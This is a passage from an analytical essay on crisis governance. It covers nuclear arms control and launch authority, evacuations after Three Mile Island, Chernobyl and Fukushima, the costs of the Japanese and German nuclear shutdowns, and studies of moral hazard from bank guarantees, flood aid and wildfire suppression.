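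The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission, which strengthened civilian control over the military. It also carried wartime secrecy into peacetime and cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1943 Britain and the United States had agreed that neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, but this agreement also lapsed. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained close cooperation with the United States in 1958.

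In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, inspect the rest and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

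The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the failure of the Baruch Plan probably explain only a small part of the arms race. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, before either existed, and spies had already supplied much of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 but more than 30,000 in the 1960s, and most of that growth followed the Soviet test and the Korean War. The Act did more to cause Britain's separate programme. The Baruch Plan could have prevented much more if it had succeeded, but the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other so deeply that they might not have accepted any workable version of it.

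### Launch authority and treaties in 2026

In 2026, the US president still has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict their first use, including one that would require notice to Congress before a strike made without a declaration of war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorised launch.

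A president considering a first strike will often have time to consult, so requiring a second person's approval would cause little delay and could prevent a serious error. Officers can already question an order and must refuse an illegal one, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation more often than refusal. Informal checks are even weaker. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon, but they had no legal duty to do so.

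Governments have also committed to keeping humans in control. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them, but the agreement included no way to check compliance. Human control protects against error only if people have the time and information to disagree with a computer, as the officers did in 1979.

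New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as PolicyRisk notes. It provided for inspections and regular data exchanges, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without this information, each country knows less about the other's normal activity and may find it harder to recognise a false alarm.

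## Nuclear power accidents and the rules made after them

Officials facing a damaged nuclear power plant usually have hours or days to act, rather than the minutes that a missile warning allows. But they still have to decide before they know how bad the damage is, and moving people in a hurry can kill some of them. American, Soviet and Japanese officials divided this responsibility in different ways:

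| | Three Mile Island (US, 1979) | Chernobyl (Soviet Union, 1986) | Fukushima Daiichi (Japan, 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order people to leave | State governor, on federal advice | Commission from Moscow | Prime minister, though the prefecture acted first |
| Time until people had to leave or received advice to | About 56 hours | About 36 hours | About 6 hours |
| People who left | About 144,000, most of them unasked | About 116,000 in 1986 | About 165,000 at the peak, including tsunami evacuees |
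| What lasted | Emergency-planning rules, an industry inspection body | An exclusion zone, international agreements | A new regulator, a long national shutdown |

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could only advise on evacuation. The governor of Pennsylvania could order one, but towns and counties would have had to carry it out. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that no town within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. It found that the NRC had neglected such planning, partly because it trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly to avoid alarming the public.

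On the morning of 30 March, NRC staff near Washington recommended an evacuation because they thought a radiation reading taken by helicopter directly above the plant's vent came from ground level outside the plant. State officials tried to get the recommendation withdrawn. Shortly after 10 a.m., NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie assured Governor Richard Thornburgh that nobody needed to leave, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Hendrie suggested only that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh told everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. At about 12:30, after Hendrie had changed his advice, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

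That applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, probably in part because the messages kept changing. Officials also disagreed about what to base their advice on. Pennsylvania's radiation bureau told Thornburgh that the measured levels required no action, while Hendrie worried about what the reactor might release next. Hendrie's concern was reasonable, because an evacuation that waits for high readings starts too late. But predicting a release required understanding the reactor's condition, which the NRC did not for about two days.

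Over the weekend, some NRC officials wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could soon burn or explode, and the commissioners began to draft new evacuation advice. The officials had ignored correct information from some of their own staff and from an employee of the reactor's manufacturer. National laboratories and two other manufacturers corrected the mistake on Sunday, much as independent radars showed NORAD's alarm later that year to be false.

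Centralisation did help with information and supplies. At Thornburgh's request, the NRC sent one expert, Harold Denton, to speak for it from the site, and communications improved. The federal government and industry also delivered large supplies of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, within two days of deciding to get them. But from Saturday the head of the state's emergency agency no longer attended the governor's briefings, so local civil defence had to follow the accident through the news.

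Thornburgh lifted his advice on 9 April, but the rules that followed lasted much longer. In 1980 the NRC began to require an approved emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant as a condition of its licence. This nearly gave local governments a veto. Suffolk County in New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the new Shoreham plant, and in 1989 the plant's owner agreed to give up the reactor, which had cost nearly $6 billion and had never operated commercially.

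### Inspection by peers

American power companies realised that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced staff from other plants to watch operators at work and reports privately to each company's chief executive. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in safety after the accident and a surprising success for self-regulation.

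The companies had good reasons to cooperate. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant. The commentator Jack Devanney points out that American law, which also caps nuclear liability, makes the companies share the cost of a large accident. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant could hardly get insurance without it.

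Emergency shutdowns, which often indicate a fault or an operator's mistake, fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), was not solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's owner changed little until the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure within the industry probably works best when a regulator can step in if it fails.

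Regulators can fail too. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 American plants. The NRC had declared some of these problems resolved as early as 1978. In the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a Republican Congress turned against the stricter regulation that had followed the accident. INPO has lasted, and it helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which other countries review under an international safety convention.

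INPO may contribute most to resilience by spreading news of small failures. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A system for sharing reports of such incidents helps with many kinds of failure, including ones that no regulator has thought to write a rule about.

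### Chernobyl

The Soviet government had far more power to move people than any American official, but it was slow to learn what had happened at Chernobyl. Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, about three kilometres from Pripyat, a town of some 49,000 people. The plant's director reported low radiation levels to his superiors, although the plant's civil defence chief had measured much higher ones. Local officials waited for instructions, and the authorities cut long-distance telephone lines. Children went to school that Saturday and played outside. A government commission arrived from Moscow in the evening and decided overnight to evacuate the town.

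The evacuation itself took only about three hours on Sunday afternoon. More than 1,000 buses, many of which had waited nearby overnight, emptied the town.

Secrecy explains only part of the 36-hour delay in evacuating Pripyat. Soviet guidelines made evacuation optional above an expected radiation dose of 250 millisieverts and compulsory only above 750, and some officials thought residents would receive less. But local officials could have told residents at once to stay indoors with the windows shut, which would have taken almost no effort.

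Withholding information did more damage outside Pripyat. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Many children in the countryside kept drinking contaminated milk. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, and 15 of these patients had died. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation attributes a large share of the cancers to that milk. A prompt warning about milk could have prevented many of them without evacuating anyone.

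Secrecy also contributed to the explosion. In this type of reactor, pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Engineers had seen this happen at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had explained the danger to the operators at Chernobyl, who pressed the button seconds before the explosion.

Once the Soviet government accepted how serious the Chernobyl accident was, it mobilised on a scale that a decentralised system would have struggled to match. Soldiers, miners and builders enclosed the ruined reactor in a steel and concrete shelter by November 1986. About 600,000 people took part in the clean-up over several years, and many of them were exposed to radiation. Twenty-eight firefighters and plant workers died of acute radiation sickness in 1986.

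The authorities moved about 220,000 more people after 1986, when they had time to measure and deliberate. *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear*, a summary by the pro-nuclear group Generation Atomic, describes a study that weighed the cost of relocation against the gain in life expectancy. The study concluded that the Soviet authorities had moved five to ten times too many people between 1986 and 1990. This criticism applies mostly to the later relocations, not to the decision to empty Pripyat.

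The accident also led to a 1986 international agreement that requires governments to promptly notify countries that a nuclear accident might affect. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded an association that inspects plants much as INPO does.

### The evacuation around Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Officials widened the evacuation as conditions got worse:

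| Time | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 8:50 p.m. | Leave if within 2 km (from the prefecture) |
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | Leave if within 3 km (from the national government) |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Leave if within 10 km |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Leave if within 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors if 20 to 30 km away |

The prefecture gave the first order without waiting for Tokyo and was slightly faster than the national government. The national government had a computer system for forecasting where radiation would spread but did not share the early results with the towns. Many people from the town of Namie fled to a district in the path of the fallout.

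The evacuation was deadliest for people who were already frail. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the move, some after hours on buses without medical care. In a study of five nursing homes, residents died at about 2.7 times the usual rate after they were moved, but the rate varied widely between homes, which suggests that better preparation could have prevented many deaths. The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident had already noted that the NRC expected to give a few hours' warning of an evacuation, while hospital administrators said they would need substantially more time.

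Japan counts a death as "disaster-related" when a local panel links it to the hardships of a disaster rather than to a direct injury. An elderly evacuee who dies of pneumonia in a crowded shelter might qualify. By 2024 Fukushima Prefecture had counted more than 2,300 such deaths. Some of these people had lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause every death. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) cites a narrower newspaper count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015.

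Radiation has killed far fewer people. In 2018 the government attributed a death to it for the first time, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson projected about 130 eventual deaths from radiation, assuming that even very small doses cause some cancers.

These figures alone do not prove that the evacuation was a mistake, because it also reduced radiation deaths. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimate that radiation would have killed at most 245 more people if everyone had stayed, far fewer than died from the evacuation. *Fukushima tritiated water release* (2023), which sharply criticizes radiation rules, calls the evacuation "most likely unnecessary" but concedes that this is easy to say afterwards.

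Officials could not know in March 2011 that the release would stay so small. That month, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo. Quickly ordering the nearest towns to evacuate was therefore reasonable. It is harder to defend moving bedridden patients without doctors, or keeping some towns closed for years after officials had measured the radiation.

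### Japan's shutdown and the price of electricity

By May 2012 none of Japan's reactors was running, although no emergency order had closed them all. In May 2011 the prime minister asked one company to close its Hamaoka plant, and it did, although he had no legal power to require it. Other reactors stopped for routine inspections and did not restart, because the government added safety tests and, by custom, companies needed the consent of local leaders. Two reactors later restarted for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015 because many people could block a restart.

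Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose. Neidell and colleagues studied whether the higher prices led to deaths in cold weather, since most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. Prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only about 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. Regulators also approved the increases at different times, so the researchers could compare changes across regions and months, using data on 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014.

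A 10 per cent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent after a month or two. Hours below freezing raised the death rate, and raised it more where electricity had become more expensive. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease, as one would expect if homes were colder. The study adjusted for seasonal patterns in each city and nationwide changes in each month.

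The study estimates that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28 per cent of Japan's population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide, assuming that people elsewhere had similar weather and reacted to prices in the same way. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident. This conclusion depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,232 evacuation deaths and 130 projected radiation deaths combined.

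The shutdown policy also caused only part of the price increase. The disaster had destroyed or damaged several reactors, which could not have run under any policy, and oil was expensive in 2012. The government could also have kept the reactors closed and helped poorer households with heating bills, which would have prevented some of the deaths at a cost to taxpayers. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths caused by pollution from the extra coal and oil.

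In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that the government's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The campaigns were a short-term response to a power shortage, and the government could have made them safer by telling older people to keep cool even if that used more electricity.

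### Germany's phase-out

In Germany, an emergency order was soon replaced by a permanent law. Days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government arranged for the seven oldest reactors to close for three months. That summer, parliament permanently closed these seven and an eighth that was already offline, and required the rest to close by the end of 2022. A court later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully by ordering the Biblis plant to close without giving its owner a proper hearing. Because the new law had already replaced the order, the ruling could lead to compensation but not to a restart.

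Fukushima was only part of the reason for this law. An earlier government had adopted a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's government had postponed it months before the accident. Even under the older plan, some of the reactors would have closed within a few years.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) applies machine learning to hourly power plant data to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. People still quote a figure of about $12 billion from an earlier draft.

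The estimate depends on what would otherwise have happened. If the 2002 plan would have stayed in force, less of the harm is due to the 2011 decisions. Jarvis and colleagues also compare the phase-out with keeping the reactors open, but Germany could have closed reactors and coal plants together if it had built other power sources sooner. Europe also caps carbon emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany may lead to cuts elsewhere. Those cuts would not offset the main harm, which is from local air pollution and falls on people who live nearby.

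Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident at them. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate this risk for the phase-out to be worth its cost, and a rough calculation supports them. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. At that rate, ten average reactors out of the world's 400 or so would have about a 1 in 2,900 chance of such an accident each year. Avoiding that chance would be worth €3 billion a year only if the accident cost almost €9 trillion, more than 50 times the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Germany's oldest reactors may have been more dangerous than average, but probably not 50 times more dangerous.

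Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close existing reactors than to avoid building new ones. Germany and Japan already have to dispose of decades' worth of spent fuel, and a few more years of operation would only add to the amount. Continued operation still faces practical limits. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the cooling pools at three Japanese plants will be full within five years and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal.

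### Safer plants and displaced risks

Japan's most valuable reform was probably its new regulator. Before 2011, the agency that oversaw reactor safety belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced that agency in 2012 and has acted against the industry's interests. In 2020 it made a reactor at the Sendai plant close because the owner missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor.

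Even an independent regulator relies on companies for much of its information. In January 2026 it emerged that the owner of the Hamaoka plant had falsified earthquake data. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator later found an attempt to hide evidence from its investigation. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned. The regulator stopped a restart based on false data, but the scandal revived public distrust of nuclear power.

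Some of the new equipment protects mainly against a repeat of Fukushima, and some is useful more widely. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant now has a 15-metre seawall and several backup power sources, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). The seawall protects only against the sea, but the backup power can also help after a fire, an earthquake or an equipment failure.

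The long shutdowns mostly shifted Japan's risk from nuclear accidents to dependence on imported fuel. Fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 per cent of its electricity generation in the four years after the earthquake, which left the country more exposed to events such as the oil crisis of 2026. Germany had a similar problem when Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, and it kept its last three reactors open until April 2023.

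Long shutdowns also erode staff experience. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* quotes the head of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as saying that half of the staff at its Unit 6 had never worked at an operating plant. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen ($7.4 billion) on safety improvements there, but new equipment does not give staff that experience.

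### Restarts and reversals up to 2026

Several governments and companies have since returned to nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

In February 2025 Japan's government dropped its goal of reducing dependence on nuclear power. It now wants nuclear plants to supply 20 per cent of the country's electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 per cent, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). In July 2026 it announced a plan to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s. So far, 15 of the country's 33 reactors have restarted.

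Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the first reactor that TEPCO has restarted since the accident at its Fukushima plant. The governor of Niigata approved the restart in November 2025, and the reactor started in January 2026. TEPCO stopped it twice after alarms before commercial operation began on 16 April. The company had planned to finish work on Unit 7 in August 2029, but Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports a further delay of more than a year because the reactor's anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule.

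## Moral hazard from rescues, guarantees and relief

TEPCO survived the Fukushima accident because the Japanese government put 1 trillion yen into the company in 2012 and advanced much of the compensation TEPCO owed to evacuees. A bankruptcy would have endangered those payments and perhaps Tokyo's electricity supply. But other power companies could see that the government would not let such a firm fail. If any of them spends less on safety for that reason, the rescue has caused moral hazard. TEPCO's shareholders had lost most of their money by the time of the rescue, so the other companies may equally have taken the case as a warning.

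Economists have looked for moral hazard from real guarantees and real help mostly among banks and among people who live with floods and fires.

### Why governments break a promise not to help

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the basic problem with an example of houses on a flood plain. In the example, society would be better off if nobody built there, so the government says it will never build levees for people who do. People build anyway because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they exist.

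A hypothetical example shows how sensible choices by families and the government can leave society worse off. Living on the flood plain is worth $10 million more to a group of families than living elsewhere. Floods would cost them $30 million, and levees would cost taxpayers $20 million. If the families believed the government would not build levees, they would stay away, because their flood losses would exceed the benefit of living there. Once they have built homes, however, $20 million of levees prevents a $30 million loss, so the government pays for them. The families gain $10 million and taxpayers lose $20 million, so society is $10 million worse off than if nobody had moved there.

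Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. Wiser officials would not solve the problem, because even an official who weighs every future consequence correctly may order the levees. The families chose where to live years earlier, based on a guess about what the official would do, and no decision the official makes now can change that choice.

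A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. So would a rule against helping people who build there, if people believed it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which uses the same example but with cash for flood victims instead of levees, argues that promises of "no bailouts" lack credibility without a binding rule. But a parliament that can pass such a rule can also suspend it when television shows families stranded by a flood. Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is more encouraging. Governments generally keep their promise to protect inventors, even though society would gain most by letting every company copy a drug once it exists. Inventors have lawyers and lobbyists to hold governments to that promise, but hardly anyone campaigns for refusing to help flood victims.

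The economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma, in a 1975 essay. A kind person would rather help someone in trouble than not, however the trouble arose, and people who know this have less reason to avoid trouble. The economics magazine ProMarket explains that Buchanan saw the dilemma as partly a matter of "strategic courage", because the Samaritan may have to refuse help once, and watch someone suffer, to make later threats of refusal believable. The Cato Institute describes America's National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968, as an attempt to escape this choice by selling people insurance before a flood, but Congress kept giving relief after floods too.

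Firms can also make a rescue unavoidable by all taking the same risk. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows this in a model where banks can grow faster by borrowing for short periods, but then need fresh loans in a crisis. A central bank can help them by cutting interest rates, which also costs savers money and keeps bad projects alive throughout the economy. Part of this harm is the same whether 3 banks are in trouble or 30, so the central bank cuts rates only when many are.

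Suppose there are ten banks, each failure costs the economy 10, and a rate cut costs 50. If three banks gamble and lose, the central bank lets them fail, because a rate cut would cost more than the 30 it would save. If eight gamble and lose, it cuts rates to save them, because their failure would cost 80, and the two careful banks have given up profits without any benefit. Each bank therefore does best by copying the majority.

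Farhi and Tirole conclude that banks will choose risks that go wrong at the same time. Breaking large banks into small ones would not help, because the danger comes from the total risk they take. They favour making banks, or at least those a government would be most tempted to rescue, hold more assets that they can quickly turn into cash. They also argue that a rescue makes the next crisis more likely, because it reveals that the central bank will give in to pressure for a rescue and makes short-term borrowing cheaper. This is a precise version of the claim that central action in one crisis leaves a society worse prepared for the next. But banks may not have reasoned this way before 2008. They may have bought the same mortgage investments simply because they shared a mistaken belief about house prices.

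### What a rescue does to precaution

A self-interested person or firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the reduction in accident probability multiplied by the loss they would bear themselves.

If an accident at a chemical plant would cost the owner $100 million, a safety system that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5 to 2 per cent is worth up to $3 million a year to the owner. If the government is sure to pay 80 per cent of the loss, the owner bears only $20 million, and the same system is worth only up to $600,000 a year.

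| Yearly cost of the system | Worth buying without a rescue? | Worth buying with an 80% rescue? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $2 million | Yes | No |
| $4 million | No | No |

The rescue changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $600,000 and $3 million. A study of very cheap precautions could therefore find no moral hazard even where there is a lot of it.

Owners can spend too little on precaution even without a rescue, and a rescue makes the shortfall larger. If the accident would do another $400 million of damage to neighbours who cannot make the owner pay, the system would be worth up to $15 million a year to society, but the owner would still spend no more than $3 million.

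A government can avoid the problem by helping only owners who took the precaution. The owner's expected cost is $2.4 million a year with the $2 million system and an 80 per cent rescue, and $5 million without either. The owner therefore has more reason to buy the system than if the government offered no help at all. But this works only if the government keeps its promise not to help careless owners, and Kydland and Prescott expect it to break that promise.

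### German banks that lost their guarantee

Until 2001, German public authorities guaranteed the debts of publicly owned savings banks and of the Landesbanken, larger banks that belonged to the federal states and the savings banks. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was an illegal subsidy. On 17 July 2001 the Commission and Germany agreed to end the guarantee, but the banks could issue guaranteed debt for another four years. Because a legal complaint rather than a banking crisis ended the guarantee, researchers can study its effect separately from the effects of a crisis.

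Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched groups of the 452 German savings banks to 87,702 business customers from 1996 to 2006. They scored each customer's safety using five financial ratios, such as profits to assets. After the savings banks lost their public guarantee, the average score rose by 7.5 per cent and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. Customers also paid about half a percentage point more interest, although they were safer than before. Savings banks that had been riskier beforehand changed the most. Other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, made no similar move towards safety, so a general trend towards caution is unlikely to explain the change.

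The guarantee had probably encouraged risky lending, but some of that lending may have been worthwhile. The law required savings banks to give local firms easy access to credit, and a few of the customers they dropped were perhaps sound young businesses with weak financial statements.

Two other studies of the same event found that banks took more risk, not less:

| Study | Banks | Risk after the guarantee ended |
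|---|---|---|
| Gropp and colleagues | Savings banks | Lower |
| Körner and Schnabel | Savings banks | Higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | Landesbanken | Higher |

*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that the Landesbanken began lending to riskier companies, and at lower interest rates, than other banks did. The change was greatest at those that expected their credit ratings to fall furthest. Before the crisis of 2007, seven Landesbanken also came to sponsor about 7 per cent of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that financed mortgage investments and others.

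Their explanation is the best objection to the usual view that guarantees make banks careless. A bank that expects large profits has a lot to lose by failing, and a guarantee raises those profits by lowering its borrowing costs. Suppose a bank's future profits are worth 100 without a guarantee and 150 with one. If the guarantee gives the bank a 20 per cent chance of rescue, failure costs it 120 on average (80 per cent of 150) instead of 100, so it has more reason to be careful. If the chance of rescue is 80 per cent, failure costs it only 30. A modest guarantee can therefore make a bank more careful by increasing the profits it stands to lose, but a nearly certain rescue makes it less careful.

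The Landesbanken's expected profits fell as soon as the four-year transition began, but investors who bought their guaranteed bonds during it still had no reason to ask how the banks used the money. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end guarantees.

The disagreement about the savings banks is harder to resolve. Körner and Schnabel (2013) argue in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* that the Landesbanken passed their higher borrowing costs on to the savings banks, which lost value and therefore took more risk. Yet Gropp and colleagues found safer borrowers in the regions whose Landesbank was downgraded more. They judged risk mainly from the accounts of business customers, which may explain some of the difference because those accounts leave out everything else a bank invests in.

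In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006 to see whether those that could expect a rescue got into trouble more often. Comparing rescued banks with the rest would not answer this, because every rescued bank was already in trouble, often through bad luck. So they predicted each bank's chance of a rescue partly from regional politics, which should affect a bank's behaviour only by changing its chance of a rescue. Banks with high expectations of rescue (one standard deviation above the average) had a 9.4 per cent chance of getting into distress in a year, against 6.6 per cent for those with low expectations (one standard deviation below). Regional politics may also affect the local economy, which would make the estimate less reliable.

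The rescuers were mostly insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, so moral hazard can arise without a government rescue. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), an earlier version of the study, covers 3,517 banks and also tests whether supervisors can reduce moral hazard. Warnings, which supervisors used often, did not weaken the link between expected rescue and distress. Fines weakened it on almost every measure of risk. Action against managers, such as restricting their powers, weakened it only on the main measure. These results fit the condition for precaution, because a manager who expects a fine bears a loss even if the bank survives.

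Who organises the rescue also matters. *The Political Economy of Decentralization* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2020) examined 148 cases between 1995 and 2010 in which a German savings bank needed new capital. The capital came either from taxes, through the local politician who chaired the bank's supervisory board, or from the statewide savings banks' association. Politicians were about 30 per cent less likely to step in during the year before a local election than in the year after. Banks were no more likely to get into trouble in one year than in the other, so the election date influenced who ran the rescue more or less at random.

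The central rescues turned out better. Over the next five years, the share of bad loans fell by 2.9 percentage points more at the banks that the associations rescued than at the others. Banks that local politicians rescued lent more to politically connected firms, and incomes and employment grew more slowly in their counties. This is evidence for central control, but the associations also differed from the politicians in other ways. They spent money that other savings banks had paid in, and they often shrank the failing bank or merged it with a neighbour, which would have reduced a local politician's own power.

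### Flood aid and flood insurance

*Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compares American flood insurance purchases with federal disaster aid from 2000 to 2011. Grants to households reduced average cover the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That is about 3 per cent of the average policy, but more than the average flood grant of $2,984. Low-interest government loans had no systematic effect, as one would expect, since a household that has to repay the money still bears most of the loss.

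The grants did not change how many people had insurance, probably because the law requires recipients to buy it. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) uses a survey of households near the Gulf Coast and avoids this complication by leaving out any that might have received aid before. Among the remaining 548 households, those who expected to qualify for home-repair grants were 25 to 42 per cent less likely to have flood insurance.

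This large effect appears only after a statistical correction. An earlier study of the same survey had found that people who expected aid were more likely to be insured, perhaps because well-informed people both buy insurance and know about grants. Landry and colleagues corrected for this using the local history of aid and the area's representation in Congress, assuming that these affect insurance only by changing what people expect. That assumption is debatable because places that have received a lot of aid may also flood more often.

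Other American studies conflict too. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for clean-up and public infrastructure reduced the share of people with flood insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports 5.2 per cent more policies in the year after a federal payout. Both findings could be right, because households that receive payouts must buy insurance, and a recent flood reminds people of the danger.

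Buying insurance is also different from preventing damage, for example by raising a house. Landry and colleagues cite one study in which New Yorkers in flood-prone areas who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their homes. In another, German homeowners who expected aid took more protective measures, while some tenants took fewer. Many people also lack flood cover because they misunderstand their insurance, rather than because they expect a rescue. In one American survey, 43 per cent of households wrongly believed that their ordinary home insurance covered floods.

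### Firefighting as a subsidy

Firefighting protects homes in fire-prone areas much as levees protect homes on flood plains. American federal agencies spent about $43 billion fighting wildfires between 1985 and 2017, much of it to protect private homes, according to the NBER's *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020). Homeowners and the local authorities that permit building in these areas do not take this cost into account, because the federal government pays it.

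Baylis and Boomhower (2023), in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, used firefighting records to estimate how much more agencies spend on a fire because homes are nearby, and then calculated what this protection is worth to each home over time. In the most dangerous places, it can exceed 20 per cent of the home's value. The subsidy per home is largest where houses are scattered, since protecting five houses can cost nearly as much as protecting fifty.

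These figures measure the subsidy, not how many extra houses people built because of it. Some owners would pay the full price to live in a forest, but the subsidy is large enough to influence many decisions. A government could remove it without letting any house burn, either by charging owners a yearly fee that rises with the fire risk or by making counties pay part of the firefighting bill when they allow building in dangerous places. Either policy is much more credible than a threat to withhold fire engines.

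### The cap on nuclear liability

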